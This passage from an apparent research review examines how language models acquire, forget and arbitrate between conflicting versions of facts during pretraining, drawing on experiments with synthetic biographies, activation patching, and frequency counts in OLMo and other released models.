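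| 110M, no years | 51 | 88 | 42% |
| 350M, no years | 50 | 116 | 57% |
| 682M, no years | 49 | 118 | 58% |
| 110M, years in every record | 53 | 73 | 27% |
| 350M, years in every record | 55 | 90 | 39% |
| 682M, years in every record | 54 | 87.5 | 38% |

Ordered models also needed 29% to 54% fewer steps to learn a fact about a new person. Across all updates, the reduction ranged from 27% to 58%. The advantage persisted with other optimisers and when the experimenters trained all the weights instead of a small added set.

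To explain the difference, they derived an approximate law for the number of steps, N:

N ≈ D / (η A ‖g₀‖₁)

D is the initial gap between the log probabilities of the old and new values, and η is the learning rate. ‖g₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the initial gradient's entries. A is a constant fitted once for all the models. The denominator estimates how much of the gap an average step closes. If the old employer starts with a probability of 0.9 and the new one with 0.0001, D is ln(0.9/0.0001), or about 9.1. If each step closes 0.18 of this gap, the update takes about 51 steps.

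Most of the ordered models' advantage comes from the gradient. In the 110M models trained without years, the ordered model's gap was 1.27 times as large as the shuffled model's, but its gradient was 2.82 times as large. The law therefore predicts that the ordered model needs 0.45 times as many steps (1.27/2.82), or about 40 instead of 88, and it needed 51.

Much of this error comes from using the same A for both models. During an update, the shuffled model's speed averaged 1.8 times its initial value, compared with 1.3 times for the ordered model. Correcting for this raises the prediction to about 55 steps. Across all 18 models, the law's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the observed numbers. The law does not explain why date order produces larger gradients, though text whose answers keep changing may favour weights that are easy to change.

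### Old knowledge under new people

Later text can damage earlier knowledge without contradicting it. Zucchet and colleagues trained their standard model on biographies of 64,000 people, then on biographies of new people only. Performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. The loss on the original people rose almost to the level of guessing, although the model still predicted some of their attributes correctly.

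Further training did not cause this damage when it used people the model had already partly learned. In the earlier run with 8,000 common people and 120,000 rarer ones, extra training on the rarer group raised accuracy on that group from about 50% to nearly 70%. The damage therefore seems to come from adding new names rather than from continued training itself.

New biographies could cause the collapse by disrupting the model's attention patterns or by altering what its feed-forward layers store. Zucchet and colleagues tracked the attention patterns during the collapse and found that they changed very little.

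They then trained a tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention to link 8,192 random "names" to 30 possible values. Adding new pairs caused the same rapid collapse, so changes in feed-forward storage are enough to produce the pattern. This result does not prove that they are the only cause in a language model, but the stable attention patterns are evidence against the main alternative.

In another experiment, they trained a model on facts about eight groups of people, one group after another, while the learning rate fell almost to zero. Late in the run, the model forgot less but also learned less, and it finished with better knowledge of the second-to-last group than of the last. Pretraining runs often lower the learning rate towards the end too, so presenting a fact last does not guarantee it an advantage.

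### Repeating the earlier version

A common remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the old text into the new. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, replay helped the model recover its knowledge of the original people and reduced the final damage, but it did not prevent the initial drop in that knowledge.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified one-layer transformer theoretically. If training continues long enough on new text alone, the model's final predictions depend entirely on that text. Penalising changes to important weights slows the forgetting but does not change the final predictions. With replay, which mixes old text into the later training, the final predictions become a mixture of the old and new answers, weighted by their shares of the later training text.

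Suppose a model first trains on a thousand texts giving a person's birthplace as Lyon, then on a long mixture in which 10% of the texts about that person give Lyon and 90% give Turin. By this theory, the model should end up matching the frequencies in the second stage alone, with a probability of 0.9 for Turin. The first thousand texts affect how long this takes but not the final value. Real training often stops well before the model reaches that value, so earlier texts can still influence the answer.

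Replay mainly protects the facts it includes. Wang and colleagues found that, with a fixed amount of replay, the model forgot less when they repeated one biography of every original person than when they repeated two biographies of half of them. When Zhao and Zhu tested Gemma on similar facts that the replayed text left out, it had lost about a quarter of its correct answers about past years.

Training later facts through varied examples also helped when O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts in a row. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 46% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 1% when the training for each fact repeated a single statement. The researchers also tried to keep the updates for different facts from overlapping in the weights. This reduced the overlap but did not clearly improve retention, which was 46.7% on the harder questions with this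 method and 44.4% without it.

Among the facts taught by repetition for which the model failed every test question, the typical fact's statement still kept 69% of the log probability it had gained in training. A later fact can therefore determine a model's behaviour without erasing the earlier one. *Fresh in memory* (2025) finds that the order in which a model trained on different sets of facts can be decoded from its internal activations.

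### Whether early text has an advantage

Some evidence seems to show that early text influences a model more than later text. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, describe a "primacy bias", in which early training makes it harder for a model to learn from later text. They trained models with 100 million, 500 million and one billion weights, and split the training into two halves. The first half used either English or other material (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). The second half always used 75% English and 25% other material. Models that started with the other material finished with a higher loss on English than models that started with English.

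However, the two groups also saw different amounts of English, which made up 87.5% of the training text for models that started with English and 37.5% for the rest. Harwani and Zheng judged that each half was long enough for the models to mostly converge, but the extra English could still explain part of the gap.

Their experiments with small image classifiers are less affected by this problem. Some networks trained first on images with random labels, then for four times as long on images with mostly correct ones. Narrow networks trained this way ended up less accurate than networks given correct labels from the start, while the widest networks were almost unaffected. Yet by the end, the small networks had also largely lost the random labels from the first phase.

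Early training can therefore hinder later learning even if the model forgets the early material. This is different from the model keeping the first version of a fact it saw. Harwani and Zheng compared whole bodies of data rather than two answers to the same question, so their results are consistent with a later version of a fact replacing an earlier one. The results suggest, though, that a small model may learn the later version less well.

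### Facts that contradict common knowledge

A model has already seen common knowledge many times, so a few later texts that contradict it might not have a lasting effect. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested how long the effect of such texts lasts. While finetuning PaLM 8B on ordinary instructions, they inserted short false paragraphs, one of which said that mammals appeared 79 million years ago. Each paragraph placed several keywords where they contradicted common knowledge. A mundane version used the same keywords in sensible places, and a third version jumbled the words.

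The model forgot the false paragraphs quickly at first, but the forgetting then levelled off. After seeing them only 10 times, it could still predict some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. It forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much faster. Models with between 128 million and 24 billion weights also retained the false paragraphs. The paragraphs even affected unrelated answers, where the number 79 appeared as the running speed of mammals.

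The false paragraphs and the finetuning task changed the model's weights in nearly perpendicular directions (a cosine similarity of 0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction). This could explain why the task did little to erase the false paragraphs, but not why the mundane paragraphs faded faster.

The 10,000 steps also involved little text. Most of the experiments used batches of two examples, so the model saw about 20,000 examples, compared with about 20 million sequences in 10,000 of OLMo's steps. The experiments covered only five false facts, and the finetuning text was not designed to correct them. The results show that a late, surprising version of a fact can outlast unrelated training, but not that it would survive repeated statements of the truth.

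### Ten early exposures against two late ones

On the web, the older version of a fact often appears on more pages than the newer one, because it has had more time to spread. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two models with six billion weights on 2.5 trillion tokens each. One model trained on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order, and the other on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024. They tested both models on more than 7,000 facts that change over time, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in a given year.

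The ordered model had more up-to-date knowledge, while the shuffled model did best on older periods. Fabre and colleagues suggest the shuffled model may have done so because older facts appeared more often. *Set the Clock* (2024) had found a similar lag in released models. The comparison cannot precisely measure the strength of either effect, because the two models trained on different ranges of years and a 2024 crawl still includes many old pages.

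The forgetting curves for invented facts allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a model sees ten texts giving Lyon and later two giving Turin. Assume that both cities start out equally probable, that every exposure adds the same amount to a city's log probability, and that the Turin texts do not erase any of Lyon's gain. Lyon then stays ahead as long as

10 × R(Lyon) > 2 × R(Turin),

where R is the share of its gain that each version still retains. Immediately after the last Turin text, R(Turin) is 1, so Lyon needs to have kept more than 20% of its gain. On the fitted line for OLMo's 7B model, Lyon falls to that level after about 4,100 steps, or 17 billion tokens. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment with a 1B model, retention fell to 19% after around 30 billion tokens. The ten early exposures should therefore beat the two late ones unless at least 17 to 30 billion tokens separate them.

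Even then, Turin's lead could be short. If the last Lyon text came 8,000 steps before the last Turin text, Lyon catches up after about 75 more steps on the same fitted line, because Turin's recent gain fades quickly while Lyon's older one barely changes. If fading were the only process, the answer of a model tested well after both versions would depend mostly on how often each version had appeared.

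Direct overwriting could change this result. Let k be the share of Lyon's remaining gain that survives the two Turin texts. The condition becomes

10 × k × R(Lyon) > 2 × R(Turin).

If the last Lyon text came 1,500 steps earlier, R(Lyon) is 0.31, and Lyon stays ahead only if k is above 0.65. Turin moves ahead if its two exposures remove more than about a third of what Lyon has left.

In Zhao and Zhu's experiment, the model usually named the last employer even when an earlier one had far more exposures, which suggests that overwriting can be strong. But the last employer typically had about 18 exposures in the ordered records, not two, and the training text contained only biographies. Sun and colleagues measured persistence after as few as ten presentations, but their later text contained no competing version.

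Nobody appears to have measured k for contradictory facts in ordinary pretraining. An experiment would have to vary the number of exposures to each version separately from the gap between them, and track the log probabilities of both answers long after the last exposure. It would also need to cover several learning rates, because the same two texts change the weights much less near the end of a run than in the middle.

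## How contradictory versions are held inside the model

A model's answer does not show what happened to the version it left out. Training on Turin may have erased Lyon from the weights. The model may instead have blended the two into one association that gives each city some probability. Or it may store them separately, in which case the right prompt or the right change inside the network should bring out either one.

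Zhao and Zhu's experiment with date-ordered biographies suggests the third possibility, because their model gave the latest employer by default and an earlier one when the question included a year. But the year distinguished the versions in that experiment, and researchers have to look inside the network when there is no such detail.

### Two tools

The logit lens shows which answer a transformer would favour if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It converts that layer's activations, the numbers the model computes there while processing a prompt, into token probabilities in the same way the model normally converts those of its last layer.

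*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), activations from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" replace those at one place in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output shifts from "Rome" to "Paris", the activations at that place carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

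### One person, two universities

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou used both tools in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They continued pretraining four models on their 2,000 synthetic biographies and the 1,000 contradictory second versions, which each change the person's university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. Each invented name starts with a different token, so the next token after "University of" shows which version the model gives. They also trained a control copy of each model on biographies of the same people, without the contradictory versions.

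The conflicted models came very close to frequency matching. GPT-2 XL gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.434 and 0.414. In all four models, the first version received between 49% and 51% of the two versions' combined probability.

The two versions differ more in individual cases than in these averages. In GPT-2 XL, the gap between them averaged 27 percentage points, whichever version led. Across five wordings of each prompt, each version came first at least once for 49% of people in GPT-2 XL and for 65% to 69% in the other models. If a fair coin toss decided which version came first for each wording, the figure would be about 94%, so a model's preference for one version of a person's biography partly persists across wordings.

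Pham and colleagues conclude that the models retain two versions that can be recalled independently. The result shows that neither version had disappeared, but it does not rule out blending. If a model held a single association in which the two versions were almost equally strong, a small change in wording could also change which one it gave.

### Uncertainty in the last layers

The team next applied the logit lens to every layer and measured the entropy of the predictions. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 1 bit when two tokens share it equally. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell together in the conflicted model and its clean twin until about layer 40. It then kept falling towards 0 in the clean model but rose towards 1 bit in the conflicted model. The other three models showed a similar late split.

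Pham and colleagues suggest that a model's prediction forms early and that the competing version affects it only in the final layers. However, the lens reads the last token of the prompt. The recall circuits that form during the learning plateau retrieve facts at the person's name, then pass them to that token. The two versions could therefore already be mixed at the name and reach the last token late.

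The early confidence is also hard to interpret. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls the logit lens "often brittle", and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that it is less reliable in early layers. Low entropy does not show that the model has already selected the right university, since even the clean models gave the correct answer an average probability of only 0.60 to 0.66.

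### Making the other version win

To test which components affect the model's answer, the team selected prompts on which the conflicted model gave the second version. They replaced some of its activations with those of the clean twin on the same prompt and counted how often the answer flipped to the first version. They patched either one whole attention layer or 30 attention heads chosen for each prompt from across the network.

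They repeated the test with real facts from a dataset called DynamicQA, after training the models on both original and altered versions. The table gives the share of answers that flipped:

| Model | Invented facts, best layer | Invented facts, 30 heads | Real facts, best layer | Real facts, 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 68.1% | 14.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 80.5% | 42.5% | 52.6% |
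| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 97.8% | 30.3% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 92.1% | 27.4% | 35.4% |

GPT-2 XL's low rate for single layers makes sense given that one version typically led the other by 27 percentage points. In a related test that took activations from prompts about other people, patching layer 44 shifted the average gap between the versions by less than six points.

Targeting heads worked better than targeting layers in every model. Much of this advantage may come from combining heads from several layers rather than from heads being smaller units, because patching only the five strongest heads within a layer flipped fewer answers than patching the whole layer. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this possibility.

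Real facts were harder to flip in all four models. Both versions of each fact had probably appeared in the original pretraining data, in unknown proportions, so the clean twin was not entirely free of the conflict.

### Evidence that the losing version survives

Patching in activations from a clean twin supplies the first version from outside, so a flipped answer does not prove that the conflicted model still held that version. Two other interventions avoid this problem because they use only the conflicted model's own activations.

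In one intervention, the team switched off the attention heads that contributed most to the second version. For invented facts, the first version then became the answer in 43% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. When they spared the heads that strongly supported both versions, this rose to 67% to 99%. In the other, they multiplied the output of the heads that favoured the first version by five. This flipped 84% to 99% of answers about invented people and 48% to 78% of answers about real facts.

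Switching heads off gives better evidence that both versions coexist than amplification does, because it adds no support for the first version. The amplification test is less conclusive than its high success rate suggests. Multiplying a small signal by five might also make the model name a university from neither biography, and Pham and colleagues do not report testing this.

However, most of the selected heads helped to deliver both answers, so the two versions do not have entirely separate routes to the output. After the team removed heads that contributed strongly to both versions, an average of only 7 to 14 heads remained for invented facts and 5 to 11 for real ones.

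### No general conflict-resolving head

If a model had a general mechanism for settling contradictions, the same heads should matter for many people. The team looked for heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the 1,000 conflicts. The number of such heads ranged from 5 in GPT-2 XL to 27 in Llama. Patching them flipped 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real facts. In every model, this was less than patching the heads chosen for each prompt.

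In Llama and Qwen, the shared heads still had more than half the flip rate of the individually chosen heads on invented facts. These heads may just pass universities and employers to the output, whether or not there is a conflict. Pham and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a shared mechanism that is easy to find, but not as proof that none exists.

Research on conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt has found similar results. Fouilhé and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads favouring one source can switch to the other when the conflict changes slightly.

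Pham and colleagues propose that separate circuits retrieve the two versions of a fact and that the stronger signal determines the answer. Their interventions support the claim that two signals compete late in the model, but they are weaker evidence for separate circuits because the two versions share many attention heads.

### Influence is not storage

A component can affect an answer without storing the fact. The late attention heads may only carry information that other parts of the network have retrieved. Pham and colleagues did not intervene on the feed-forward layers, which earlier research has linked to factual recall.

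In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether patching can identify the best place to change a fact. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and 652 facts it knew. For each fact, they disrupted the subject's name in the prompt, restored the original activations at different layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited the weights of individual layers to replace the fact.

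Editing did not work better where restoring activations had the largest effect. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching results raised this to only 94.8%. Patching may still have found the right storage site, because an edit can override a fact from somewhere else. But a large patching effect in layer 44 of GPT-2 XL is not evidence that the two universities are stored there.

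Patching one place at a time can also miss interactions between components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that, in idealised networks, such tests cannot detect some of these interactions, and that the tests miss more as the number of components grows.

### Old versions that are hidden, and old versions that are erased

Pham and colleagues mixed the two versions together in training. When one version comes later instead, the earlier one may become inaccessible before it disappears. O'Neill and colleagues found that a model can fail every question about a fact while the statement of that fact keeps most of the log probability it had gained.

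In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, then finetuned it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those of group B. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on group A, and then slowly declined.

To explain this, they represent the subject of each fact by a vector called a key:

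k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

The vector μ is common to all facts, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys overlap. Learning a new fact changes the model's internal state for an old fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is about α for two different people. If the new answers all lie in one region of the vocabulary, these changes push every old fact in the same direction, towards that region. The model then gives answers from the wrong region, although the differences between the old facts remain largely intact.

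Once the model has learned the new facts, the network's normalisation step causes further training to reverse this common shift, and the old answers return. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift in the transformer, the collapse disappeared.

The new facts in the experiments did not contradict the old ones. In the same model, two versions of one person's birthplace would have the same key, so their overlap would be 1 instead of α. Training on Turin would then change the stored answer for that person directly, in addition to the shift that affects everyone's answers. The formula therefore suggests that contradictory text causes more real erasure than text about other people, but the experiments did not test this.

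Deliberately replacing a fact often fails to erase the old one completely. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B still gave the outdated answer to 4% to 10% of reworded questions, depending on the dataset, after a standard form of finetuning on the new answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that certain attention heads in the later layers of an edited Llama 3 8B still carried information about the original answer to the last token. Switching off these heads partly prevented the old answer from returning, much as in the experiments with two universities.

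### A record of recency

A model that keeps both versions could give the newer one if it also kept some record of when it learned each. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger looked for such a record. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases, divided the people into six groups, and finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about each group in turn, with five passes per group.

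They then asked the model a new type of question about each alias and averaged its activations for each group. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay along a line in the order the model had trained on the groups. A linear classifier could tell aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy (chance is 50%), including aliases the classifier had not been trained on.

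A group's position on this line mainly reflects when the model was last trained on it. Training the model again on an earlier group moved that group to the most recent end. Tripling the number of passes over a group also moved it toward that end, so the position reflects the amount of training as well as recency.

The signal created by the training order also persisted. After 30 further passes over all six groups mixed together, the classifier's accuracy had fallen only to about 63%. With more natural aliases and more varied wording, it fell from about 80% to 60%.

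One possible explanation is that the classifier detects how well the model predicts its answers. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* shows that activations in the same model contain this information, and suggests that recent data may stand out because its loss is lower. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger tested related explanations by matching early and late examples on several measures of confidence and activation size. Classifiers trained on the matched examples still performed well above chance at most token positions, so these measures do not fully explain the signal.

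There is no evidence that models use the signal when they answer ordinary questions. After extra finetuning on the task, a model trained in two stages could state which stage an alias came from with 80% accuracy. This shows that the model can access the information. The experiment contained no conflicting answers, so it did not test whether the information affects which answer the model gives when two conflict.

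Another test suggests that the signal would help little with contradictions. The team trained a model on every person in both stages, but with different questions in each. A classifier could then tell which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it could not tell at all. The lasting record therefore seems to show how recently the model trained on a person, but choosing between Lyon and Turin would require a record of when it trained on each statement.

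## Whether the results hold for real facts in released models

Researchers can only estimate how often a released model saw a real fact in training, and the model may infer an answer from other text. Studies of real facts still confirm that models recall frequent facts more easily. The evidence is much less clear on which of two successive versions of a fact a model is more likely to give.

### Counting real facts in OLMo's training text

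Liu and colleagues followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the first 400,000 steps of OLMo 7B's pretraining (about 1.7 trillion tokens). The facts covered 12 relations, including capitals, religions and places of birth. They measured a fact's frequency as the number of training documents that name both its subject and its object. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues had already linked accuracy on factual questions to the number of relevant pretraining documents.

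The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it was weak after 10,000 steps, 0.95 after 30,000 steps (about 125 billion tokens), and 0.93 at the last checkpoint. Accuracy in English reached about 80% by 50,000 steps and hardly rose afterwards. This fits the finding from controlled experiments that models form their recall circuits early and then use them for every fact.

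The correlation is a poor guide to single facts, however, because it describes averages over many facts and pools the languages. For each language, Liu and colleagues also looked for the frequency threshold that best separated recalled facts from the rest. The table compares this rule with a guess that ignores frequency and always predicts the commoner outcome. The percentages follow from their counts after they had excluded facts with identical names in another language:

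| Language | Facts recalled | Frequency rule correct | Constant guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.7% | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| French | 60.4% | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Spanish | 53.3% | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Russian | 31.0% | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Arabic | 17.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The rule beat the constant guess by five percentage points in Spanish and by less than two in each of the other 11 languages. In English, most of the rule's errors were on frequent facts that the model got wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had too little real exposure to these facts despite the high counts, or that the wording of the question caused the wrong answers.

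In most other languages, the exceptions were typically facts that the model recalled despite a low count. Liu and colleagues attribute these cases mainly to transfer from English. The model's internal representations of a question and its English counterpart were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it failed to recall. Training on a fact in English may therefore help the model answer a question about it in Arabic. But many of the exceptions concerned continents and religions, which have few possible answers, so guesses are more often correct. A "low" count could also be in the thousands, since the threshold for Arabic was 3,485 documents.

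### Which counts predict recall

Gottesman and colleagues trained models with up to one billion weights on their annotated Wikipedia, which gives more accurate counts. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number mentioning either one, and better than page views. Larger models did better mainly on facts with at least 100 passages mentioning both. This agrees with the experiments on synthetic biographies, in which models learned rare facts poorly because they saw them too few times rather than because they lacked space.

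*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Pythia-12B's accuracy on questions about an entity rises with both the entity's total frequency under all its names and the frequency of the exact name used in the question. The correlation with total frequency is stronger, so texts that use another name for the entity also seem to contribute to recall, much as reworded biographies do.

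*Predictable Confabulations* tested models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within single families. Recall must therefore also depend on something else that differs between families, and training data and methods are obvious candidates.

Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 steps and found that it learned frequent facts more often than rare ones but also forgot them more often. This is harder to reconcile with the laboratory results, though it may be partly because a model can only forget facts it has learned. The model also learned the largest share of facts in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest, whereas Zucchet and colleagues' model learned less late in its run. Banaei and colleagues found that text seen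 late in training adds less but its effect fades more slowly, which could explain the difference.

### Removing a fact and repeating the training

To test whether frequency causes recall, Nadkarni and colleagues applied their method of editing and replaying pretraining text to OLMo 2. They selected facts that the model first answered correctly at a particular early checkpoint and kept answering correctly at the later checkpoints they tested. They then returned to an earlier checkpoint and, in the stretch of text that followed it, replaced every document that named both the subject and the object of a selected fact with an unrelated document, nearly always of exactly the same length.

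Finally, they repeated this stretch of training, which was 500 steps for the 1B model and 150 for the 7B model. They ran each condition five times because even identical reruns produced slightly different models, which they attribute to how training is spread across processors.

Removing these documents lowered accuracy on the selected facts and barely affected other facts. But accuracy on the selected facts stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer for each relation. Moving such documents forward from the next stretch of text made the model learn many facts earlier, but not all of them. Joint mentions therefore affect what a model learns, but less than one might expect from the correlation of 0.93.

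Accuracy fell to chance only when the team replaced every document that named either the subject or the object. Those made up 17% to 44% of the documents, while documents that named both made up 0.5% to 4.7%.

Earlier exposures could explain some of the remaining knowledge, because the team did not change the text before the chosen checkpoint. According to the fitted line for the original OLMo 7B, a fact keeps about 56% of its gain after 150 steps, but this is only a rough guide because the line comes from a much later stage of training.

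A model can also answer many of these questions without having seen the fact. The test set includes Fumihiko Maki's citizenship of Japan and the Ferrari 365's manufacturer, Ferrari. A model that has learned what Japanese names look like can guess Maki's citizenship without any text about him. Removing every document that mentions Japan would also make that guess impossible, which may be why the larger intervention worked so completely. The random attributes in synthetic biographies avoid this problem.

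Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the experiment with exam-style questions, using a keyword search to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question. The results for the 7B model were as follows:

| Question set | Learned questions, original text | Relevant documents removed | Not yet learned questions, original text | Relevant documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
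| OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

The third column of figures is below the 25% expected from random guessing because the team chose questions that the model still got wrong at that point. Both interventions had clear effects, but neither made the model learn or miss every question. One likely reason is that the matching was imprecise. In samples of the best-matching documents, GPT-5 rated only 10% to 61% as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the question set and search method.

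These experiments varied whether a passage included a fact, not which version of the fact it gave. The same method could replace one name with another throughout real documents, but Nadkarni and colleagues did not try this.

### Successive holders of an office

The best evidence on conflicting versions of real facts comes from changes in who holds a job. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) used Wikidata to collect 8,746 such changes that took place between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The team tested four open-weight models that had not been instruction-tuned.

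For each change, they compared the average log probability per token of the older and newer holders' names. They did this after an undated question ("Who is the head of state of France?") and after a dated one, which asked who held the office in a year when the newer person did. They report several measures:

- The outdated-preference rate is the share of all changes for which the older name scores higher after the undated question.
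- A "parametric temporal conflict" is a change for which the older name scores higher without a date and the newer name scores higher with one.
- The filtered conflict rate counts these conflicts only among changes for which the newer name averages at least −3 nats per token after the dated question. This corresponds to a typical token probability of at least 5%.

The table also shows how often the older name still scored higher after the dated question, which follows from their published figures:

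| Model | Older name preferred, no date | Older name preferred, with date | Changes passing the filter | Filtered conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 52.5% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 50.3% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 49.5% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

The outdated-preference rate is almost the same in all four models, but it is also close to the 50% expected by chance. Naming the right year in the question lowered it by at most 4.5 percentage points, so the models still preferred the wrong person about half the time. Much of the apparent preference for older facts may reflect a failure to learn who held the office when, or greater familiarity with one of the names.

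The selection of cases also slightly favours the older name. The older holder must have served for at least 180 days, but the newer one has no such minimum. Some changes happened in 2024, but Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023. The newer person is not always the current holder either. One pair is Nicolas Sarkozy and François Hollande, and Hollande left office in 2017.

The filtered conflicts are better evidence that a model has stored a newer fact and still favours the older one, but the filter is lenient. A two-token name whose tokens have probabilities of 0.003 and 0.99 passes with an average log-probability of −2.9 nats, although the whole name has a probability of only 0.3%. When generating text freely, the models often produced definitions or other text instead of names, and no method reliably made them produce the newer name. Hossain and colleagues therefore show that the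 models can favour the newer name in a comparison, which is easier than producing it.

Some of these preferences were also weak. The team edited the models' internal activations along the direction in which a date normally shifts them, which switched 29% to 62% of the filtered conflicts to the newer name. Edits of the same size in a random direction still switched 18% to 31%.

### Why the older name sometimes wins

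One explanation is that the training data contains more text about the older holder. Hossain and colleagues tested this only indirectly, by comparing models, and did not count mentions of either name. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, as one would expect if the newer holders had appeared in enough text for the models to learn their names but in less text than their predecessors.

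The training text of released models leans towards earlier years. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases of the form "In [year]" in OLMo 2's pretraining data, which runs to 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. They also estimated a model's date from how well it predicts texts from different periods. This method placed Llama-3.1-8B in May 2019, more than four years before its data ends.

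Yet a large amount of old text does not make every prediction outdated. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave 13 models openings such as "In 2021 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs with those of present- and future-tense verbs. The year at which the past tense stopped being more probable was, on average, within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. The model only has to match how often each tense follows a given year, so it doesn't matter that 2008 appears more often than 2022. In OLMo 2, the predicted tenses closely followed counts from the training text, and the turning point in the 7B model moved from 2022 to 2024 when the second training stage introduced different data. This is good evidence that models trained on real text match frequencies within a context that includes the year.

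A question without a year lacks that context, and the present tense does not supply it, because Sarkozy is the president in texts from 2010 and Hollande is the president in texts from 2013. Without a date, a model's choice between the two names could therefore depend only on how often each appeared in training. Consistent with this, putting a phrase such as "In 2014:" before the question switched the answer to the newer name in 61% to 81% of Hossain and colleagues' filtered conflicts. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team had selected cases in which the answer already responded to a date worded differently.

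An instruction to give the most up-to-date answer switched only 15% to 42% of answers. The models may be unable to identify the current year. When van Adrichem and colleagues prompted the pretrained OLMo 2 7B to state the current year, its answers averaged 2016. It consistently gave 2023 only after instruction tuning.

A third possible explanation is the order of the training data. Models trained on text in date order tend to give the latest version of a fact, and shuffling the text removes the advantage of later versions. Hossain and colleagues could not test this explanation because they compared finished models without varying the order of the training data. They found that giving a date can lead a model to produce the newer name. Their results don't show whether the older name wins without a date because it appeared more often or because later text had no advantage.

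They also suggest that data from similar periods makes models conflict on the same facts. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, compared with 38 for the two Qwen models, which have the same design and training data. But Mistral and Llama also had many more conflicts overall. Given the number of conflicts in each model, both overlaps are about five times what chance would produce, so the comparison is not evidence that similar data periods matter more than a shared design.

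### What the counts leave out

Results for real and invented facts agree most closely on the value of repeated exposure and of a marker such as a year. They differ most on how much learning depends on direct statements of a fact. A model cannot learn an invented birthplace without such statements, but OLMo 2 still learned many real facts after Nadkarni and colleagues removed the recent documents that could have stated them.

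Popularity further complicates the comparison because a popular subject has more texts, and those texts probably vary more in wording and name the subject more clearly. Gottesman and colleagues found that the frequent facts their model answered correctly had a larger share of passages naming both entities explicitly. They did not change the passages to test whether explicit names were the cause.

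The effect of text quality is just as hard to isolate. OLMo 2's second stage of pretraining uses a smaller, more carefully selected collection of text. This text also comes last in pretraining and reads as if it were written in a later year. If a model starts giving a newer version of a fact during that stage, the cause could be the text's quality, its position in training or its more recent date.

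Related facts may matter most for prominent offices. Conflicts were most common for heads of state, at 6.6% to 23.5% of changes depending on the model. A former president continues to appear in texts about elections, treaties and ministers, many of which imply the link between the person and the office without stating it. Counting only sentences that name the president would miss this indirect support, which could lead a model to favor the older name even if both names had equally many direct statements.
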